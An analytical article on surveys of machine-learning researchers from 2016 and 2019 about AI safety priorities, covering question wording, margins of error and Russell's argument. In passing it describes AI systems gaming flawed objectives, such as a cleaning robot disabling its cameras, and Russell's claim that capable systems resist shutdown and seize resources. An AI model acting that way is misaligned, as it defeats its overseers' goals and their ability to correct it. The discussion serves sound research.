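# Surveys of machine-learning researchers on the priority of AI safety research, 2016 to 2021

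## Why researchers were asked about AI safety

In 2016 and 2019, two overlapping teams surveyed people who had published at the main machine-learning conferences. Both teams asked many questions about the future of artificial intelligence (AI), including how much priority AI safety research should get compared with its priority at the time. In 2016, 48 percent of those who answered wanted it to get more. In 2019, 68 percent did, but the second team gave respondents a different definition of safety research.

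Machine learning is the part of AI in which a training procedure adjusts a system until it does well, rather than programmers writing the rules it should follow. Programmers supply examples, or a numerical score for the system to raise by trial and error. To build a speech recogniser, for instance, they train it on recordings and their transcripts. In the years before 2016, these methods brought quick progress in computer vision, video games and the board game Go.

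Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at annual conferences. Two of the leading general ones are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, called NIPS until 2018) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which reports the 2016 survey, called them "two of the premier venues for peer-reviewed research in machine learning". Other specialists review each submission and the organisers accept only some, so an author there has recently done research that peers judged good enough to publish. The lists of authors are also public, and researchers can sample from them in the absence of a register of AI researchers. These authors tend to be early in their careers (the median in the 2016 survey was six years), and they work on machine learning, so the lists miss much of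 robotics and the older branches of AI.

### What "AI safety research" meant around 2016

The term "AI safety" had no settled definition. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), an influential attempt to define it, came out in June 2016, while the first survey was still running. The paper focused on accidents, defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from the poor design of a real system. Its running example was an imaginary office-cleaning robot. If the designers reward the robot whenever it sees no mess, it could earn the reward by switching off its own cameras. If they reward it only for moving a box across the room, it may knock over a vase on the way, because its objective doesn't mention vases. In both cases, the failure comes from the robot doing exactly what a flawed specification tells it to do.

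Robustness was another large topic. A system that performs well on data like its training data may fail on different data while remaining highly confident. The cleaning robot might use harsh chemicals in an office because they worked on a factory floor, or try to wash somebody's pet. Amodei and colleagues wanted methods that would let a system recognise inputs unlike its training data. They listed privacy, fairness, security and transparency as related subjects. Transparency, also called interpretability, is the effort to understand what a complicated system is doing.

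Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley had much longer-term worries. They studied what might go wrong with machines far more capable than people. Amodei and colleagues acknowledged this work but thought that discussing extreme scenarios could become needlessly speculative, and that one could argue for studying accidents without doing so.

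Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, combined near-term and long-term problems in a single agenda. For the near term, they separated verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validity ("Did I build the right system?"). For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that is tasked with cleaning up as much dirt as possible, and can empty its own container, will satisfy its specification perfectly by repeatedly dumping and collecting the same dirt. They also included security against attackers, human control over systems already in operation, and questions of economics, law and policy. Their long-term problems included verifying systems that rewrite themselves. More than 8,000 people signed an open letter supporting this agenda.

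A researcher could easily consider work on robustness urgent and the study of superhuman machines a waste of time, or care about both. Anyone who wanted to ask whether "AI safety research" deserved more priority therefore had to decide first what the term covered.

### The dispute over what researchers believed

In 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about machines far more capable than humans in almost every domain and how their makers might lose control of them. The entrepreneur Elon Musk, the physicist Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates of Microsoft then issued public warnings. In 2015 the computer scientists Thomas Dietterich and Eric Horvitz wrote in *Rise of Concerns About AI* that discussion of AI had "jumped into the public eye", with "several luminaries" describing a threat to humanity's future.

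None of those three famous men worked on AI, and sceptics said so. In May 2015 the writer Ramez Naam asked what "actual AI researchers" thought and went to four of them. One was Michael Littman of Brown University, who called predictions of computers suddenly turning on people "simply not realistic" (Polhemus, 2015, *Michael Littman Quoted By The Libertarian Republic On The Risks Of AI*). The blogger Scott Alexander objected that journalists kept quoting the same few sceptics, and he listed researchers who took the risk seriously in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. His list included Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook; Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind; and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most-used textbook on learning by trial and error.

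Neither list could show how common its view was among researchers. Alexander included only people who had made "multiple strong statements" on the subject, so his list proved only that concerned experts existed. Naam's list of four had the same limitation. Public statements also may not have matched private opinion. Alexander quoted Russell as finding that senior colleagues who had never voiced concern in public were privately taking the issue seriously. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research project on the effects of advanced AI, led the 2016 survey. She later wrote in *Some survey results!* (Grace 2017) that it is hard to tell "a loud minority" from "the vocal tip of an opinion iceberg" by voiced opinion alone. In *AI hopes and fears in numbers* (Grace 2017), she explained that a collection of quotations doesn't show how many people might have spoken or which views get into print.

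Alexander also claimed that the two camps hardly disagreed about what to do, and Krakovna (2015) repeated this with approval in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*. On Alexander's reading, sceptics would let a few bright people start on the preliminary problems as long as nobody panicked or banned anything, and the worried camp asked for the same. If he was right, researchers who differed wildly about the danger might still agree about the research, but nobody had counted how many did.

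By then governments were also asking for expert opinion. In 2016 the White House science office invited public comments on AI, and MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reproduces several of the replies. Stephen Smith, for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, wrote that "most AI researchers are skeptical about the prospects of 'superintelligent AI'". Sven Koenig, for the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, complained that the media featured "celebrity non-experts". In its own report, the office relied on what it took to be an expert consensus that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that long-term fears should have little influence on current policy. Later that year the AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued from a poll of AAAI fellows that experts did not share such fears,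 and MIT Technology Review published a rebuttal, *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*.

Machine-learning researchers would have to do most of the technical safety work, so their willingness to do it matters. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), who reported the safety results of the 2019 survey in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, added that people close to a technology are well placed to notice new risks and can choose whom to work for. In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against the company's computer-vision work for the US Department of Defense, and Google did not renew the contract. These reasons for surveying researchers do not show that they are good forecasters.

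### The survey of 2012 and 2013

One survey on advanced AI was already widely used. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom had sent a short online questionnaire to four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, the attempt to build machines with broad, human-like ability), members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited living authors in AI. Bostrom drew on the answers in *Superintelligence*.

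| Group | Invited | Answered | Response rate | Median year for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence | Mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 2048 | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 111 | 72 | 65% | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek AI association | about 250 | 26 | 10% | 2050 | 6% |
| 100 most-cited authors | 100 | 29 | 29% | 2050 | 8% |
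| All | about 549 | 170 | 31% | 2040 | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom asked four questions, apart from some about the respondents themselves. They defined "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine able to do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person, a lower standard than Grace and colleagues later set for the same term. The first two questions were which research approaches would contribute most to it, and by what year it would exist with a probability of 10, 50 and 90 percent. The third was how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of its arrival, and within thirty. For the fourth, respondents divided 100 percent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, they put a total of 31 percent on the two bad outcomes.

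This survey was a weak measure of the profession's opinion, because 115 of the 170 answers came from philosophy and AGI conferences that Müller and Bostrom had themselves organised or hosted. Toby Walsh, in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), pointed out that only 29 respondents belonged to the group of leading AI experts, and that people who work on AGI might be disposed to expect it early. The table partly supports him, since the AGI group gave the earliest date and the highest probability of catastrophe, three times that of the most-cited authors. When the 2016 results appeared, Alexander welcomed them on Slate Star Codex partly because the new sample did not rely on "weird futurist conferences".

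Refusals may also have skewed the results. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, declined to answer "such a biased questionnaire" and said that even drafting it was a waste of time. If many of those who didn't reply felt the same way, the results would overstate how seriously experts took the subject. Müller and Bostrom tested this by pressing 28 people who had not replied, three of whom then answered. Their dates gave no sign that the majority who hadn't replied expected machine intelligence later than respondents did, but three people are far too few to tell.

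Even a better sample would not have shown whether the respondents supported safety research. Müller and Bostrom concluded that their results "should be reason enough to do research" into the effects of superintelligence, but they had not asked the respondents whether they agreed. Nor can support for such research be inferred from the forecasts. Horvitz and Dietterich, quoted in Microsoft's *Artificial intelligence is raising concerns*, wanted computer scientists to keep investigating loss of control even if the danger looked tiny and remote. Russell and colleagues compared such research to home insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. Smith called safety research urgent and asked for funding in the same AAAI submission that reported scepticism about superintelligence. Conversely, Grace noted that a person who expects disaster may oppose more safety research because the situation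 looks hopeless.

Earlier polls were mostly about when human-level or general AI would arrive. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, knew of 19 such surveys, going back to 1972. Risk came up occasionally. Müller and Bostrom recount that the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists in the early 1970s and included a question about an eventual "takeover" of human affairs by machines. About half of those who answered it thought the risk negligible and most of the rest thought it substantial, but the question did not cover what the field should do about it.

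### The two main surveys and how to read them

Grace and colleagues ran the 2016 survey from 3 May to 28 June. They emailed the 1,634 authors they could contact from the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, and 352 responded. Zhang and colleagues ran the 2019 survey from 16 September to 13 October. They contacted 3,030 researchers, drawn from authors at the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences and people who had answered in 2016, and 524 completed at least part of the survey. The results on safety and governance came out in 2021. Allan Dafoe and Baobao Zhang, who both had political science affiliations in 2016, worked on both surveys.

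The response rate, the share of invited people who answer, was 21 percent in 2016 and 17 percent in 2019. A low rate does not skew the results if the people who answer think much like those who don't, but it does when the topic itself attracts some people and puts others off, as it did with Dreyfus.

Both teams asked about priority on a five-point scale. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full 2016 wording, in which the options were "much less", "less", "about the same", "more" and "much more". A headline figure such as 48 percent combines the top two. It shows the share of respondents who wanted safety research to have a higher priority, but not how much higher, since "more" could mean ten extra researchers or ten thousand, and each respondent had their own guess about how much safety research was already being done.

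A sample will differ a little from the whole population by chance, and the margin of error shows how large that difference is likely to be. At the usual 95 percent level, if someone repeated a survey many times with new random samples, about 95 in 100 of the resulting ranges would contain the true figure. For an evenly split question, the margin is roughly 5 percentage points either way with 350 answers and about 10 with 100. It doesn't account for people who refused to answer or for badly worded questions. Each participant in the 2016 survey received only a random selection of the questions, so the margin on any one question can be much wider than the total of 352 respondents would suggest.

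## The 2016 survey and its question on priority

Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the 2016 survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. Grace, Dafoe and Evans listed the Future of Humanity Institute as an affiliation. The team thanks that institute, the Future of Life Institute (a charity that works on catastrophic risks from technology) and the Open Philanthropy Project (a grant-maker) for their support, and Nick Bostrom for inspiring the work. These close ties to organisations that already favoured safety research are a good reason to check the wording of the questions, which AI Impacts has published in its *2016 ESPAI questions printout* (Expert Survey on Progress in AI). Respondents could not have learned of the ties from the questionnaire while answering it, because the opening page mentions only Yale's ethics committee and the team's names appear on the last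 page, with MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) beside two of them.

The team developed the questions by interviewing machine-learning researchers. On the opening page, they promised confidentiality and estimated that the survey would take 12 minutes. They offered $250 to every tenth person who finished, an average of $25 per completed survey.

Twelve minutes was realistic only because nobody saw the whole questionnaire, which had seven steps:

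1. When high-level machine intelligence would arrive, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A smaller group got questions about the automation of jobs instead.
2. Whether technological progress would speed up dramatically after that.
3. How good or bad the result would be for humanity in the long run, on a scale ending in "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".
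4. One of three topics: what drives progress in AI, how far the respondent's own area had come, or why people disagree about AI's future.
5. When AI would manage four tasks, such as folding laundry, out of a list of 32.
6. Safety, with one block of questions on Stuart Russell's argument that a capable system with a badly specified goal may do serious harm, and another block on priority.
7. The respondent's background.

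Before respondents reached the priority question, they had spent several minutes on questions about machines that outperform people at everything, and many had just estimated the probability of human extinction. They may have read "AI safety research" with superintelligence in mind, whereas without the earlier questions they might have thought of self-driving cars. It's hard to guess how this affected the answers, since it could have made the subject seem more pressing to some respondents and more fanciful to others. The team did not try putting the question first for comparison.

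### What counted as safety research

Everyone who was asked the priority question first read a definition of AI safety research. It covers any AI-related research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks of AI systems", rather than research mainly aimed at improving what the systems can do.

The survey defined safety research by its purpose, not its subject. Suppose two teams study why an image classifier fails in fog. One wants a higher score on a standard test, and the other wants to prevent car crashes. Only the second team is doing safety research by this definition, even if both publish the same method. Plenty of work at NIPS and ICML is done for both reasons, so respondents could reasonably have disagreed about how much safety research their field was already doing.

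A clause in brackets then narrows the definition by counting only the risk that research removes "beyond what is already accomplished for those goals by increasing AI system capabilities". For instance, a car that detects pedestrians better will hit fewer of them, but its makers would have wanted better detection anyway. Without the clause, a respondent could have argued that improving AI makes it safer and counted much of machine learning as safety research. But the clause also makes respondents guess how much risk ordinary progress will remove, and those with the most faith in that progress would presumably see little left for safety research to do.

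The definition does not specify which risks it covers. They could be near or distant, and could come from accidents, misuse or economic disruption. Respondents had to infer the range from four examples.

The first example was making machine-learning algorithms easier for humans to interpret, for the sake of safety and robustness. The wording again excludes work focused on improving capabilities. Interpretability was a familiar topic at these conferences, and few people would have found it alarming. The second example was research on "long-term existential risks from AI systems", meaning risks of human extinction or an equally permanent disaster. Bostrom's institute and MIRI did this kind of work, which many researchers in 2016 thought premature or silly. The third was AI-specific formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification. The last was policy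 research on how to "maximize the public benefits of AI".

The policy example doesn't fit the definition very well, because maximising benefits is a different aim from minimising risks. An economist studying how to spread the gains from automation would qualify under the example but perhaps not under the definition. The example also shows that the 2016 definition was never limited to technical work. There is no example about privacy, fairness or security, which Amodei and colleagues had listed as neighbouring subjects. Respondents could count these as "potential risks", but nothing prompted them to.

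Respondents could give only one answer covering every kind of safety research. Somebody who wanted much more interpretability research and no existential-risk research had to average the two. A respondent who answered "more" may have meant any of the four examples, or something else, so the 48 percent can't be divided up among them. The survey software offered a random tenth of respondents an optional box for comments on how they interpreted the question, and another tenth a box for the considerations behind their answer. With so few people eligible, there can't have been many comments, and Grace and colleagues report none of them.

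### What the question asked

After the definition, the survey asked "How much should society prioritize AI safety research", relative to its current priority. Society includes governments, companies, charities, philosophers and economists, as well as machine-learning researchers. A respondent could think that the government should fund more work on AI risk while believing that NIPS already had enough papers on it, or without intending to change their own research. The result is therefore weaker evidence than it might seem of what the field itself wanted to do.

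The question also did not mention what would get less money or attention if safety got more, although giving something priority normally means putting it ahead of something else. People tend to find it easier to support more of a good thing when no trade-off is mentioned, so I would expect fewer respondents to answer "more" if the question included one.

 Against this, the answer options were balanced, with two steps down, two steps up and a neutral middle.

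The question had no "don't know" option. Unsure respondents could skip it or pick "about the same", so this middle answer probably mixes people who thought the current level was right with people who had no view. The second group may have been sizeable, since a third of respondents answered "a little" or "very little" when asked how much thought they had given to when high-level machine intelligence would arrive.

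### The answers

Grace and colleagues published the answers in a table at the back of their paper. Five years later, AI Impacts repeated the survey with new respondents. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) lists the 2016 answers for comparison, with slightly different figures.

| Answer | 2016 answers in the 2017 paper | 2016 answers as listed in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Much less | 5% | 5% |
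| Less | 6% | 8% |
| About the same | 41% | 38% |
| More | 35% | 35% |
| Much more | 12% | 14% |
| Total | 99% | 100% |

In both versions, "about the same" is the most common answer and the median. Respondents who wanted more outnumbered those who wanted less by about four to one, and mostly chose "more" rather than "much more".

The paper's text and tables don't include the number of people who answered the question, which is needed to calculate a margin of error. That number must be well below the survey's total of 352 respondents. The block on Russell's argument and the block on priority are both labeled "6 of 7", so each person probably saw only one of them. The printout omits some of the rules the software used to assign questions, so it doesn't show how many people were assigned to each block.

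Counts from other steps help a little. At step 4, which had three alternative blocks, AI Impacts reports 118 answers to the question about misunderstandings of AI. In another of the three blocks, each person got three out of five questions, and the five questions drew 333 answers in total, which implies about 111 people. An even three-way split of 352 would be 117, so the software seems to have divided people about equally there, and few had dropped out by that point. If it also divided them equally at step 6, about 176 people got the priority question. The margin of error at the 95 percent level is then

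1.96 × √(0.48 × 0.52 / 176) ≈ 0.074,

or about 7 percentage points either way.

The split may not have been equal, though. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 259 people got the direct question about machine intelligence at step 1 and 97 got the version about jobs. If the split at step 6 was as uneven, the margin of error would be 6 points for the larger group and 10 for the smaller one. Seven points is a reasonable working figure, but it rests on an inference about the software.

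With that margin, the true share of authors who wanted more safety research could have been anywhere from about 41 to 55 percent, assuming that the respondents were typical of the rest, so the survey can't show whether a majority of the field wanted more. Nor can it show that "about the same" was the most popular answer in the field, because its 6-point lead over the single answer "more" could easily arise by chance in a sample of this size. It is much safer to conclude that more authors wanted an increase than a decrease, because the gap between 48 and 12 percent is 36 points, with a margin of about 10.

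### Why the figure is 47, 48 or 49 percent

Writers quote three different figures for the share who wanted more. In the paper's table, "more" and "much more" add up to 47 percent. In the text, Grace and colleagues write that 48 percent wanted more and 12 percent less, although the table adds up to only 11 percent for less. They kept the 48 and the 12 in a later version.

Rounding can explain the gap between 47 and 48. In an invented example with 170 respondents, 9 chose "much less", 11 "less", 69 "about the same", 60 "more" and 21 "much more". Rounding each share separately gives the percentages in the table, which add up to 99. But the 81 people who wanted more are 47.6 percent of the total, which rounds to 48, and the 20 who wanted less are 11.8 percent, which rounds to 12. The table and the text can therefore both be right. If they are, 48 is the better figure because it was rounded only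 once.

The 49 percent comes instead from the 2022 listing, where the share for "about the same" is 38 percent rather than the paper's 41. The shares for "less" and "much more" are each 2 points higher than in the paper. Rounding cannot explain a 3-point difference, so AI Impacts must have used a somewhat different set of answers or processed them differently. Three points is only about five of the 176 respondents.

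AI Impacts does not document the reason. It updated its page on the 2022 survey to describe how the team had cleaned the data, such as by deleting percent signs and ignoring logically impossible probabilities. These steps apply to numbers that respondents typed in, but the priority question was multiple choice.

Several versions of the 2016 data seem to have been in use. The paper's text says 67 percent of respondents thought progress was faster in the second half of their career, but its table gives 65 percent, a gap too wide for rounding. The paper also reports 352 responses but gives demographic data for 406 respondents, without explaining the other 54. On a question about whether AI could set off an explosion of technological progress, the 2022 listing of the 2016 answers differs from the paper by a point in two places. AI Impacts also says that a few people may have answered a slightly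 different version of another question in an initial round, and that it left those answers out. Including early or partial answers in one tabulation but not another could produce a shift like the one in the priority question, but this is a guess, and the documents don't link any of these discrepancies to that shift.

Results in this series of surveys are sometimes revised slightly. In their 2024 paper, Grace and colleagues note that one forecast from the 2022 survey moved from 2059 to 2060 because of "small code changes and improvements to data cleaning", but there is no such note for the priority question.

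For most purposes, the choice among the three figures makes no difference, since all lie well within the margin of error. The published figure is 48 percent, but 49 percent is more suitable for comparison with the 2022 survey because AI Impacts listed the two sets of answers side by side.

### What the team concluded

The priority question is a minor part of the paper. The abstract is about forecasts and doesn't mention safety research. The result is the last of four key findings. It has the heading "Society should prioritize research aimed at minimizing the potential risks of AI" and a single sentence giving the 48 and 12 percent figures.

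That heading overstates the result by reading as a recommendation from the profession. Slightly fewer than half of the respondents wanted safety research to have more priority, and those who answered "about the same" did not say whether they considered the existing level high or low. AI Impacts described the numbers more carefully on its own page about the survey, contrasting the "nearly half" who wanted more safety research with the "only 11%" who thought it already had too much priority. It also described "broad support" among researchers for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments, a claim based partly on the answers about Russell's argument.

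Sceptics and supporters of safety research could both cite the table accurately. It shows that 52 percent of machine-learning researchers saw no need to give safety research more priority, and that 88 percent wanted at least as much of it as there already was. Both figures include the 41 percent in the middle, who wanted its priority to stay about the same.

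## What the 2016 respondents made of Russell's argument

In the 2016 survey's other set of safety questions, respondents read a quotation from Stuart Russell about one specific danger and answered three questions about the quotation. AI Impacts reproduces these questions in its printout of the questionnaire.

Russell wrote the passage in November 2014 for a debate on the website Edge, which the computer scientist Jaron Lanier had opened with a talk. In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) described the fear of a machine takeover as a mythology that resembled religion. He imagined cheap drones that kill people and argued that it would make no difference whether terrorists or an algorithm directed them, so society should worry about the drones. In *Of myths and moonshine*, Russell (2014) thought that the decision-making itself could be dangerous if the system had the wrong goal.

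The survey team introduced the quotation as Russell's summary of why highly advanced AI might pose a risk. Many respondents would have known his name from his textbook, which may have made some of them more inclined to agree.

### The argument step by step

Russell begins by setting aside "spooky emergent consciousness". His concern is a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions, and he measures quality by expected utility. A utility function gives every possible outcome a score. To rate an action, the system multiplies each outcome's score by its probability given that action, and adds up the results:

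expected utility of action *a* = Σ P(outcome | *a*) × U(outcome)

The best decision is the action with the highest total score, whatever the score measures. A system can therefore be excellent at making decisions while pursuing a bad goal.

The first of Russell's two numbered claims is that the utility function may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. The office-cleaning robot that was rewarded for seeing no mess is an example.

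Russell's second claim is that any sufficiently capable system will try to keep itself in existence and acquire physical and computational resources, because both help with almost any task. A system assigned to prove a theorem can't finish if somebody switches it off, and it would probably finish sooner with a thousand computers than with one. It would have these reasons even if its designers had not built in any desire to survive. This tendency makes the first problem more serious, because people who notice a badly chosen goal would normally turn the system off and correct it.

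In the last part of the quotation, Russell considers a system that optimizes a function of *n* variables when the objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. He writes that the system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values, and people may care about one of those.

Suppose a system divides 100 units of water between a farm's crops and a nearby wetland. Its objective is the harvest, which is worth 10√*x* when the crops get *x* units, so each extra unit helps less than the one before. The owner also values the wetland, at 10√*y* for *y* units, but forgot to include it, so the objective depends on only one of the two variables.

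| Water for crops | Water for wetland | Harvest (the system's objective) | Value of wetland | Total value to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 70.7 | 70.7 | 141.4 |
| 60 | 40 | 77.5 | 63.2 | 140.7 |
| 99 | 1 | 99.5 | 10.0 | 109.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

The owner would do best with an even split, but the system chooses the bottom row. Because its objective leaves out the wetland, it takes the wetland's last unit of water to gain 0.5 in harvest, even though the owner loses 10. If the system could move only 10 units away from an even split, it would stop at the second row and the owner would lose less than 1. The same faulty objective does much more harm in a strong system than in a weak one, so Russell is concerned about highly advanced AI.

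Russell's claim needs the word "often" because a neglected variable goes to an extreme only when that helps the system achieve its objective. If the wetland had its own spring, the system would have no reason to drain it. The owner could also reserve 30 units for the wetland, but would have to think beforehand of the wetland and everything else the system might affect. Russell compares the problem to the story of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

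A respondent could accept parts of Russell's argument and reject others. Machine-learning researchers would recognise the point about optimization from ordinary software, but the claim about self-preservation was a prediction about systems that nobody had built. The quotation contains no date, probability or mention of extinction, and its conclusion, that a solution "may be highly undesirable", is fairly modest. Alexander, on Slate Star Codex, thought it was the standard case for AI risk in "a very normal-sounding and non-threatening" form.

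### The three follow-up questions

The team asked whether the argument points at an important problem, how valuable it is to work on this problem today compared with other problems in AI, and how hard it is compared with other problems in AI. Grace and colleagues published these results:

| Importance | Share | Value of work today | Share | Difficulty | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not a real problem | 11% | Much less valuable | 22% | Much easier | 7% |
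| Not an important problem | 19% | Less valuable | 41% | Easier | 19% |
| Moderately important | 31% | As valuable as other problems | 28% | As hard as other problems | 42% |
| Very important | 34% | More valuable | 7% | Harder | 23% |
| Among the most important in the field | 5% | Much more valuable | 1.4% | Much harder | 10% |

The fourth importance option is "very important" in the questionnaire but "important" in the paper's table. Respondents almost certainly saw "very important", since AI Impacts uses the same wording on its results page and in the 2022 rerun. Anyone who reads only the paper will slightly underestimate how important a third of the respondents considered the problem.

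The paper doesn't give the number of people who answered, but the 1.4 percent share for "much more valuable" narrows it down. That share would be two people out of 138 to 148, or three out of 207 to 222. An even split would have put 176 people in this block, and no whole number of people out of 176 rounds to 1.4 percent. Either range is plausible if the split was uneven or some people dropped out before this point. The margin of error is then 6 to 8 percentage points for the larger shares.

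The first question leaves some room for interpretation. Alexander summarised the result as 70 percent agreeing "with the basic argument that there's a risk from poorly-goal-aligned AI", but a respondent could think the argument points at an important problem without accepting every step of it. A researcher who had often seen software exploit a badly written objective could honestly have answered "very important" while thinking the part about self-preservation was nonsense.

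### Important, but less valuable to work on

Seventy percent of respondents called the problem at least moderately important, and 63 percent thought working on it was less valuable than working on other problems in AI. Since the two groups add up to 133 percent, at least 33 percent must have held both views.

The two answers are compatible. The first question specifies no date and, except in its top option, is about the problem on its own, while the second compares it with the rest of AI today. A researcher might think the field has dozens of important problems and that this one is in the bottom half.

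The wording could account for nearly the whole gap. Of all respondents, 61 percent rated the problem moderately important or lower. If all of them also rated work on it as less valuable, they would make up almost all of the 63 percent who did, and hardly anyone who called the problem "very important" would need to have given that rating. The published tables contain only the totals for each question, so the actual overlap can't be determined from them.

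Respondents may also have found the danger plausible but seen little point in working on it yet because it was so far off, which was Alexander's charitable reading. The survey's forecasts fit this. Respondents who were asked when high-level machine intelligence would be as likely as not to exist gave a median answer of 40 years away. Others were asked how likely it was to exist within ten years, and their median answer was 1 percent.

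Alexander still found the results hard to reconcile. He estimated that half the experts saw at least a 10 percent chance of such machines within ten years, 40 percent thought AI would probably then improve explosively, and 70 percent accepted Russell's point. Multiplying these shares gives 14 percent who should expect AI that might be "soon, superintelligent, and hostile", but only 5 percent ranked the problem among the field's most important.

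Alexander's first figure is too high. It seems to come from the paper's aggregate forecast, which averages all respondents and so can be pulled forward by a minority with very early dates. The medians reported by AI Impacts show that fewer than half gave a 10 percent chance within ten years. The multiplication also assumes that the three beliefs are unrelated, and Alexander acknowledged that he didn't have the individual answers to check this. The best test of the explanation from distance would be to compare how people with early and late forecasts rated the value of the work, but the published results do not include that comparison.

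Difficulty is a weaker explanation for why researchers stayed away from the problem, since only 33 percent rated it harder than other problems and 26 percent rated it easier. At least 30 percent of respondents must have thought the work less valuable without thinking the problem harder.

However, the question about difficulty doesn't quite measure whether anyone could make progress in 2016. A problem might be no harder than others once the relevant systems exist, and still be impossible to study properly before then. Some respondents may have had this in mind, but the team didn't ask whether useful work was already possible.

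Respondents had to compare the value of working on Russell's problem with that of working on other problems, so other priorities must have played some part in their answers, but the team did not ask which problems they preferred. Those who ranked Russell's problem low did not necessarily oppose work on it. On the broader question about safety research, only 12 percent wanted it to have less priority than it had at the time. If ten people in the world worked on Russell's problem, a researcher could want fifty and still think that most of the field should do something else.

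Alexander also suggested, less flatteringly, that AI researchers might treat risk the way people often treat giving to charity. People agree that they ought to give more but don't, because it would be a lot of work and make them look strange. This could explain why few researchers changed their research. It is less convincing as an explanation of the survey answers, because the team had promised confidentiality and ticking "more valuable" took no effort.

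### What respondents thought other people misunderstood

Another part of the survey somewhat supports the explanation from distance. At step 4, the team asked about a third of the respondents how far "people's concerns about future risks from AI" came from misunderstandings of AI research, with five options from "almost entirely" to "hardly at all". The team then asked them to describe the most important misunderstandings in their own words.

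The first question drew 118 answers. Grace (2017), in *What do ML researchers think you are wrong about?*, reports that most of these respondents thought the concerns rested largely on misunderstandings. Seventy-four people went on to describe one or more. One member of the team sorted the descriptions into categories and another checked the result. These were the most common specific categories:

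| What people get wrong, according to respondents | Number | Share of the 74 |
|---|---|---|
| They underestimate how far away general AI is at the current rate | 13 | 18% |
| They think AI will control people or be in conflict with them | 11 | 15% |
| They overestimate the state of the art in other ways | 10 | 14% |
| They underestimate the distance to general, open-ended abilities | 9 | 12% |
| They expect AI to make humans obsolete | 7 | 9% |
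| Fiction influences them too much | 7 | 9% |
| They expect AI to be human-like or sentient | 6 | 8% |

Smaller groups mentioned sudden events, poor reporting, and the idea that AI will go outside its programming. Two people made the opposite complaint, that the public thinks strong AI is further away than it is, and two thought people underestimated the systemic risks to society.

Grace read the three categories about distance and the state of the art as basically one view. In her paraphrase, current systems look impressive in a few demonstrations but often fail on slight variations, and nobody knows how to build a general system. The three categories have 32 entries in total, but these may come from fewer than 32 people, because the 102 entries across all categories came from only 74 respondents.

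She took this criticism seriously and tentatively concluded that general AI was probably further away than she had thought. But she also suspected that some respondents had misunderstood the disagreement. Her impression was that AI researchers often take it for granted that nobody should worry about something decades before it is likely to happen, so they assume that anyone who is worried expects dangerous AI soon. The actual disagreement may be about how early to start preparing. The same belief about when to worry would lead a researcher to call Russell's problem important but say it is too early to work on it.

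The question was very broad, as Grace admitted. "People's concerns" could mean Russell's argument or newspaper stories about killer robots, and the respondents had not yet seen the quotation from Russell when they answered. Several of the mistakes they listed do not appear in his argument. He explicitly sets consciousness aside, and the system he describes causes harm by following its objective too closely rather than by going outside its programming. A respondent could consistently dismiss most public fears about AI and then, two steps later, agree that Russell had found an important problem.

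### The chance of an extremely bad outcome

At step 3, before any mention of Russell, the team asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point and to judge its overall long-run effect on humanity. They divided 100 percent among five outcomes. Grace and colleagues report these median answers:

| Outcome | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 20% |
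| On balance good | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 5% |

The column adds up to only 80 percent because the team took the median for each outcome separately. The median probability for the worst outcome was 5 percent, but a median doesn't show how high the highest answers were. In the 2022 rerun, AI Impacts found the same median but a mean of 14 percent. Alexander compared the 2016 medians with the means from Müller and Bostrom's survey and thought they looked much like those of the most-cited authors, who had given an existential catastrophe a mean probability of 8 percent. Comparing medians with means probably makes the 2016 respondents look less worried than they were.

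The 5 percent assumes that high-level machine intelligence arrives, and it covers any extremely bad outcome. Extinction was only an example, so a respondent might have been thinking of a permanent dictatorship. The figure is easy to misread as the probability that AI will cause human extinction. AI Impacts thought it notable that scientists would give their own project a 5 percent chance of ending about as badly as extinction, but added that the figure could simply reflect "misuse of small probabilities". People are not very good at telling 5 percent from 1 percent, and a form with five boxes may encourage them to put something in each.

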